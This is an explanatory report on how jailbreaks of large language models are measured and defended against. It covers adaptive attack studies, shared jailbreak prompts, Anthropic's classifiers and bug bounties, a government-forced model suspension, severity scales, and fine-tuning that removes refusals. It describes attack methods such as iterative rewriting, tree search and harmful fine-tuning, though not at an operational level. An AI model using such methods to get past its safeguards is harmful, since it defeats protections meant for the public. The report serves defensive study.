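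People did better than the search program, but mainly as a group. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The group result is relevant to a developer with millions of users, because many people can try to get past its safeguards.

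Some of these defences are in real use. Model Armor is a Google product, and anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's filter. But a hosted model usually has several layers of safeguards, and the tests gave attackers advantages that users of a hosted model lack. The search program had access to the filter's confidence scores and could send many suspicious requests without having its account closed. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take. They report that combining several filters did not stop the attacks, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

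### Three Claude models under one method

Few studies run the same attacks on successive models from one company. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) does so with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. An AI model without safeguards carried out the attacks, with no human expert involved.

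The attacks fell into four families. Fixed disguises change the form of a request according to a set recipe. Persuasion attacks rewrite the request once, without feedback from the target. Refinement attacks rewrite it after each refusal, and tree search attacks do the same with several versions at once, dropping the weak ones.

A single AI judge tends to count any answer that begins helpfully as a success. Franco therefore used five judges from five companies and counted a success only when at least four rated the answer harmful. This rule removed 84% of refinement's apparent successes against Opus 4.8, but only 6% of tree search's against Fable 5.1. Franco gave the judges only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged, so the true success rates may be higher.

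| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Refinement (only some subjects covered) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed attacks did far worse than adaptive ones here too. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, while the six fixed disguises together succeeded 80 times, or on at most about 1% of requests. About half of the tree-search successes against each Fable model came in the first of up to three rounds, so much of the advantage came from writing a prompt for the particular request, and less from the later rounds.

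Newer models were not always safer. Across the two attack families tested on all three models, Fable 5 resisted best and Fable 5.1 worst, mainly because persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Part of that gap may exist because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with it.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised success rates about equally in every attack family. That is doubtful, because a persuasion attack has only one attempt and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, whereas tree search can recover from a poor start. Franco also notes that tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which a stronger attacker cannot explain. This suggests that the model itself changed, but an improvement on child safety doesn't show that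 Fable 5.1 became easier to persuade. Rerunning the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at similar rates against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and slightly more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's lead under tree search comes largely from declining to answer. But an attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so the unadjusted rates in the table better estimate the chance of a bypass.

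These averages combine subjects with very different success rates. In cybersecurity, attacks combining persuasion and tree search succeeded in 9.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8, but only 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. On psychological manipulation, they succeeded in 46% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A single score for a model would therefore be a poor guide to either kind of misuse. Franco's tests leave out monitoring and other parts of a real deployment that would lower the rates.

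### A defence that adapts too

Defenders can also learn from each attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each successful attack into a written rule and gives the model the most relevant rules in later conversations. The paper compares this system with defences that don't change, using two adaptive attacks with a fixed number of queries.

On the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26% to 3%. One adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the filter, and the other's success rate fell from 50% to 40%. SafeHarbor, which looks up stored safety rules, reduced the two adaptive attacks' success rates to 93% and 35%, and the new system reduced them to 18% and 8%.

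Le and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own defence, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the easiest of their three models to break. The advantage of learning from attacks was much smaller on Kimi K3, another open-weight model that was already harder to break. There, the new system let through about 10% of both attacks, compared with 12% and 14% for SafeHarbor.

### Jailbreaks that people share online

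Outside the laboratory, much of the adaptation consists of people sharing prompts and developers blocking them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days.

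Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. The small groups, which made up about nine in ten, circulated for 42 days on average, and the large ones for 208. A prompt can circulate long after it stops working, so they also tested prompts from the largest groups on three versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version.

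By November, the jailbreaks worked less often than asking directly, which succeeded about 41% of the time on all three versions, partly because the test included subjects such as legal advice. The November version refused even simple sums when they came with an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves. Rewording the jailbreaks raised their average success rate from 10% to as much as 39%, usually within ten tries.

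Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the same process from the defender's side in *JailbreaksOverTime*, also using jailbreaks from 2023. A detector trained on the first month's jailbreaks missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In a test with stricter limits on false alarms, retraining the detector weekly on its own classifications cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so their result shows how fast public jailbreaks change but doesn't show how well the detector would work against a determined attacker.

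*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) disputes that attackers and defenders are in an escalating arms race. In 2.2 million conversations, the researchers found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary use. In the one dataset that allowed comparison over time, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while toxic replies from the models became rarer in June 2023. But the researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both sides as toxic. That measure includes crude jokes and misses polite requests for malware. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks and found that they were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and grew longer over the year.

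In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) analysed 97,895 discussion threads from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025, and later added threads up to July 2026. They report that jailbreaks have been hard to find since late 2024 and usually work for only days or a week. In 2023, by contrast, the same prompts had worked about as well in June as in March. However, this recent evidence comes from forum posts rather than tests, and people with a good jailbreak have a reason to keep it quiet. Shen and colleagues had seen Discord users ask others not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

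### From a success rate to a misuse rate

These tests concern the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, which depends heavily on who is trying and how often. In one task in Nasr and colleagues' contest, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, raising the average number of tries per success from about 9 to 250. Somebody still got through, so by the researchers' standard the defence had failed. But needing 250 tries would be a serious obstacle on a service that bans accounts for repeated attempts. With some other defences, however, the share of successful submissions rose.

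A success rate also leaves out much of what makes a jailbreak useful. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak research, notes that the rate doesn't show whether an attack works reliably when repeated or carries over to other models.

The researchers decided how many attempts to make and what to ask for, so none of these rates measures misuse. Franco recorded 426 successes in 15,652 attempts against Fable 5 using persuasion and tree search. Doubling the attempts would have roughly doubled the successes, even if criminals' behaviour hadn't changed. Franco warns that, with millions of interactions a day, such rates mean a steady stream of harmful answers. But the rates apply only to harmful requests that come with a jailbreak, and the study doesn't measure how many of the daily interactions are such requests.

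Creo and colleagues come closer to measuring real use, classifying 1.6% of conversations as successful jailbreaks. But some of their data came from events at a hacking conference, and toxicity is a weak indicator of whether anyone got useful help with a crime.

Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory jailbreaks are a poor guide to what criminals do, because older and simpler tools may cost less and already fit their business. Novices on the forums found little use for AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. If most would-be attackers prefer those scripts, few may try to get past a model's safeguards, even when the safeguards are easy to break.

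## Anthropic's classifiers and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's classifiers have a longer record than most of the defences described so far, which were tested only once. The company introduced them in early 2025, paid people to attack them, rebuilt them within a year and relied on their successors when it released Claude Fable 5. Three days after that release, a reported jailbreak led the US government to force the model offline.

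### A classifier trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes common medicines and high-school chemistry. A version of Claude that has not learned to refuse writes example requests and answers for both lists. Software then translates and rewords the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from all of these and a large stock of ordinary harmless questions. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate more examples, without waiting for examples of real misuse.

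One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates, at every step, how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, generation stops. A lower threshold stops dangerous answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of prompts that attackers had written. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on the normal model, which refuses some requests. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%, so most of the reduction came from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many attackers had softened their questions so much that the answers no longer counted as harmful.

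### Two contests in early 2025

The attackers came from a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

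But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. A filter that refuses this often will stop many jailbreaks even if it is poor at recognizing them, but it is too restrictive for a commercial product.

One reported attack seemed to succeed. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had triggered. They did not count it as a jailbreak, which is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a criminal could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

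Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless subjects. In an automated test on chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

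The public challenge on chemical weapons, described earlier, ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, puts the total effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. The classifiers held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks to be universal and called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

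The 3,700 hours are the combined time of all participants, so they don't show how long the winners needed. The contest gave attackers two advantages. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weakness those users had found.

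### Repairs and a cheaper design

Anthropic made many of its repairs after tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several universal jailbreaks that the government testers found, some of them after the models had been released. The company patched some weaknesses individually, but it restructured its whole safeguard system in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have blocked that attack and not similar ones. The testers had access that criminals lack, including to versions of the models without safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' scores.

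Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, since an answer can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. On its own, that change made the safeguards 50% more expensive. The researchers recovered the money by screening in two stages. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, checks every conversation at almost no cost. It passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted sum:

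final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Each design went through its own bug bounty. Cunningham and colleagues rated a flaw high-risk if exploiting it produced answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

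| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

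The savings in computing are large and easy to measure, but the improvement in security is less certain because so few flaws were found. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed three or four high-risk flaws. If attempts are independent, chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is probably harder to break, but one flaw in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks is not strong evidence of that.

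Nobody in the bounty for the final design found a jailbreak that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Nobody did in the bounty for the previous, two-stage design either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure of a bounty's participants therefore doesn't rule out success by a better-equipped attacker.

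Jailbreaks that got past the older classifiers also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but 32% and 49% under two of the jailbreaks. An attacker who uses such a jailbreak gets worse help than the unguarded model could give, although the gap between 32% and 49% suggests that a patient attacker could find one that weakens the model less.

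In February 2026, the UK institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Both companies built countermeasures specific to that attack. The institute warned that better classifiers alone might not be enough, and recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### What a false alarm costs

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% in computation and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%. That is the drop from a refusal rate of 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. By the time Cunningham and colleagues ran their tests, the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

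Even a low refusal rate matters because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose users seek help with a weapon in 10 of every million conversations. A system that refuses 0.05% of conversations refuses 500 per million, so even if it catches all 10 dangerous ones, it also refuses 490 harmless ones. At 0.38%, it refuses 3,790 harmless conversations, and at the prototype's 44%, nearly 440,000. A company that wants to catch the last few attackers has to decide how many ordinary customers it is willing to turn away, and it faces the same choice each time it fixes a jailbreak by widening the filter.

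### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards. The company had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and had set the classifiers strictly enough that they would block many more harmless requests than those for any earlier model. It also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

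On Thursday evening, Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and a seller of access to its models, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without explaining it.

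The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, and users lost access at about ten that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

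On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, called the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

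Later in June, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. If these results are right, anyone who used the Amazon technique as the researchers did could have got the same help from a weaker model.

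Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with their findings. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

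The government's concern was more reasonable than these replies make it sound. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. On that view, the threat depended on the strength of the model behind the safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found a gap and got only minor results through it, but a skilled attacker might have done better. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about harder targets. Anthropic maintained that the technique reached only routine defensive work in the safety margin, the mostly harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution.

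Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and no details of the threat.

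The two sides' accounts of the safeguards seem to conflict. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and required more. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and considered both "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be accurate, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs closing.

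The only suggestion that anyone had misused the jailbreak came from the news site Semafor. It reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but said it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Semafor's report is very weak public evidence that the jailbreak led to misuse.

CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute because there was no standing process for assessing jailbreaks. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and grade the danger before the government decides what to do. Such a process might have shown within days whether Amazon's technique worked on harder targets.

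The suspension provides little evidence about whether circumvention raises misuse, although a sudden change of this kind could in principle do so. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time to establish a normal level of misuse, and the weaker models that could do the same tasks stayed available throughout. Neither Anthropic's account nor the officials' statements to Axios include a count of attacks before and during the shutdown.

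### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The blocking rate covers one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will block a new one.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find them without any bypass. The repair therefore probably prevented little harm of the kind that Amazon had demonstrated, while disrupting ordinary programmers' work. It would have been more useful if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable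 5 had.

More fundamentally, Anthropic objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also noted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible. A regulator that accepts this has to distinguish jailbreaks that justify a shutdown from those that need only an ordinary repair, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to do so.

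### Grading jailbreaks by severity

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic published an early version in July. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score goes to one that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences.
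- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill with language models a person needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets zero.

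The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for instance, the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example, described earlier, shows how much depends on that first criterion. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today because other tools can now find the flaw, even though the model behaves identically.

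The Amazon technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain, based on Anthropic's findings. The officials who ordered the suspension would presumably have scored it higher, because they were judging what the technique might unlock. Using the scale, both sides could have seen which fact they disagreed about, and someone could then have tested it, although the scores would not have ended the argument.

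The scale also helps explain why the number of known bypasses is a poor guide to harm. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks. If researchers then reported 60 CJS-1 jailbreaks in one month and a single CJS-4 jailbreak in the next, the count would fall from 60 to 1 while the total severity roughly doubled. CJS-0 findings would raise the count without adding to the total severity.

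Even a jailbreak's total severity does not measure the harm it causes, because none of the four criteria records how often people use it. A modest jailbreak that circulates for months among thousands of people may do more damage than a critical one that a researcher reports privately and the developer fixes the same day. Discoverability comes closest, but it describes who could get the technique, not how many people then use it against a victim. Anthropic's records of misuse, which a later section covers, give more direct evidence of such use.

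The number of known jailbreaks also depends on how hard people look for them. Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. More reports should follow, even if the model is no easier to break. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the suspension could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. If he is right, the number of known jailbreaks could fall while the number in use stayed the same.

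Anthropic's draft also has weaknesses. It adds the scores for each criterion, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another, and a powerful jailbreak that few people could find may get the same total as a weaker one that is public. It has no separate score for whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a long agentic task. CNAS's rival scale grades this as depth, and it was the main uncertainty in the UK institute's tests of Fable 5. The developer also has a commercial reason to give jailbreaks of its own product low scores. CNAS would have government agencies do the grading, but they would need access to the model and competing models to judge capability gain.

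### Biology filters and the November training delay

The balance of risks is the opposite for Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic found in its assessments that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find anywhere else, so a broad jailbreak in biology would score high for capability gain. The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

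In August, the number of biology requests that the system diverts to a weaker model fell by about 85%, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Users can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. The system still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic plans to give them access through vetting, which would make access depend partly on who the user is.

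Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how well it resists jailbreaks. A narrower classifier is not necessarily weaker if it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it leaves less margin for error.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

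The security work is relevant to circumvention because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. The delay does not affect models that are already public, such as Fable 5, and people can still try to jailbreak them.

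## Fine-tuning and downloadable models

Someone who stole Claude's weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers, but it would still refuse many harmful requests. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals, and this requires no theft when a company sells fine-tuning as a service or publishes a model's weights.

### Why more training can undo refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a long first stage of training on text. The developer then spends much less time teaching it how to behave, including which requests to refuse. This later stage changes how the model responds to dangerous questions but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain how a piece of malware works usually could explain it.

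Safety training adjusts the same weights as the original training, and nothing prevents further training from changing them again. Fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests can undo its refusals. This takes far less work than the original training because the model already has the knowledge and only its response has to change.

### FAR.AI's tests of hosted fine-tuning

Businesses fine-tune hosted models for ordinary reasons, such as getting answers in a house style. The customer supplies examples, and the company hosting the model trains a private copy that the customer uses over the internet. Because the company keeps the weights, it can screen the examples, filter the fine-tuned model's answers and close the customer's account.

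*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how FAR.AI tested these protections in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning at the time, as well as a smaller, open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1. They then gave each model a standard set of harmful requests in six categories. An AI judge recorded whether the model refused and, if it answered, how specific and convincing the answer was.

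Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and refused very few requests. The score combines how often a model answers with how good the answers look, so it isn't a compliance rate. A model could score 80% by answering everything fairly well, or by answering four requests in five perfectly and refusing the fifth.

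The judge could also overrate bad answers. One version of the DeepSeek model scored above 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, even though it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. The researchers therefore read answers from the version in their main results and found them typically detailed, but reading answers is a weaker check than testing skill. The study shows a steep rise in compliance and suggests, less firmly, that the models kept much of their usefulness.

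Under the attack, the models didn't reliably refuse any type of request. The DeepSeek model answered even its most often refused request seven times across more than 30 versions of the attack, and the other models behaved similarly. Ordinary jailbreak prompts were less effective in the same tests. Most raised the harmfulness score somewhat, but the strongest ones could make the answers less useful in ways the judge's scores didn't fully reflect.

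Google did not block harmful training examples. OpenAI and Anthropic screened them, but Murphy and colleagues got past both companies' screening. They thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on all three hosted models, so the results partly reflect the lack of one. The researchers knew of no method that would guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks.

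These scores describe the services of early 2025 and can't be used to estimate how well a fine-tuning service with its own answer filter would do today. The researchers also recommended that developers judge the danger of any model that users can fine-tune as if it never refused a request, and this advice is less dated than the scores.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company can shut down its fine-tuning service if it finds that people are abusing it. Claude Fable 5 was offline within hours of a US government order. A similar order against an open-weight model could close the official download page, but every existing copy would still work.

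The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better-protected version, but an attacker can keep the old one. Hughes and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks usually work for only days or a week on hosted models. A jailbreak for a downloaded model works for as long as someone keeps a copy of that model. Only one person has to remove the model's refusals, because that person can share the altered model with people who don't know how to train one.

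The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes this loss of control as permanent. It also gives reasons to publish weights anyway. Organisations can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### Models that barely refuse

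In several recent tests of open-weight models, the testers found almost no safeguards to remove. Safeguards barely hindered the UK institute when it tested the cybersecurity skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this with little effort. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

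Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also attempted offensive operations, according to a joint evaluation by the UK institute and CAISI. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of the institute's cybersecurity tasks. The institute did not have to jailbreak or modify the model.

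These models do have some safeguards. In the tests by Le and colleagues described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with only about a quarter of plainly harmful requests. Cybersecurity tasks are different because a professional might legitimately ask for the same work, and a developer may have decided to allow it. Someone who uses a model that allows this work to commit a crime needs no jailbreak, so counts of jailbreaks would not include that misuse.

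How much ability a model keeps after its refusals are removed matters less for cybersecurity than it might seem, because an attacker who doesn't have to alter the model can use its full ability. By contrast, jailbreaking a well-defended hosted model can make it less capable, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

### Protections that stay in the weights

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute reported early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can produce such a model while preserving harmless abilities. The institute was unsure how precisely the method could work in practice.

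*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the best-known test of filtering dangerous material out of training data. The researchers removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods, which were applied after the main training. Filtering did not harm performance on unrelated subjects. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

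Filtering therefore means the attacker has to supply the knowledge, which is harder for a novice than for a specialist who already knows what to look for. The evidence also comes from small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in a class with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as those models have. Filtering probably also works better for biology than for cybersecurity, because much of the skill needed to attack a program is also needed to write and repair one.

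AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported on 24 October that Moonshot AI had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cybersecurity abilities before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by the UK institute on 8 December, compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. Kimi matched Mythos 5, the version of Claude that Anthropic had released only to trusted organisations in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

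Moonshot's changes may still have removed some ability, and only a test of the same model without those changes could show how much. But anyone can download the changed model, and on those three ranges it is as good at hacking as the model behind Fable 5's safeguards.

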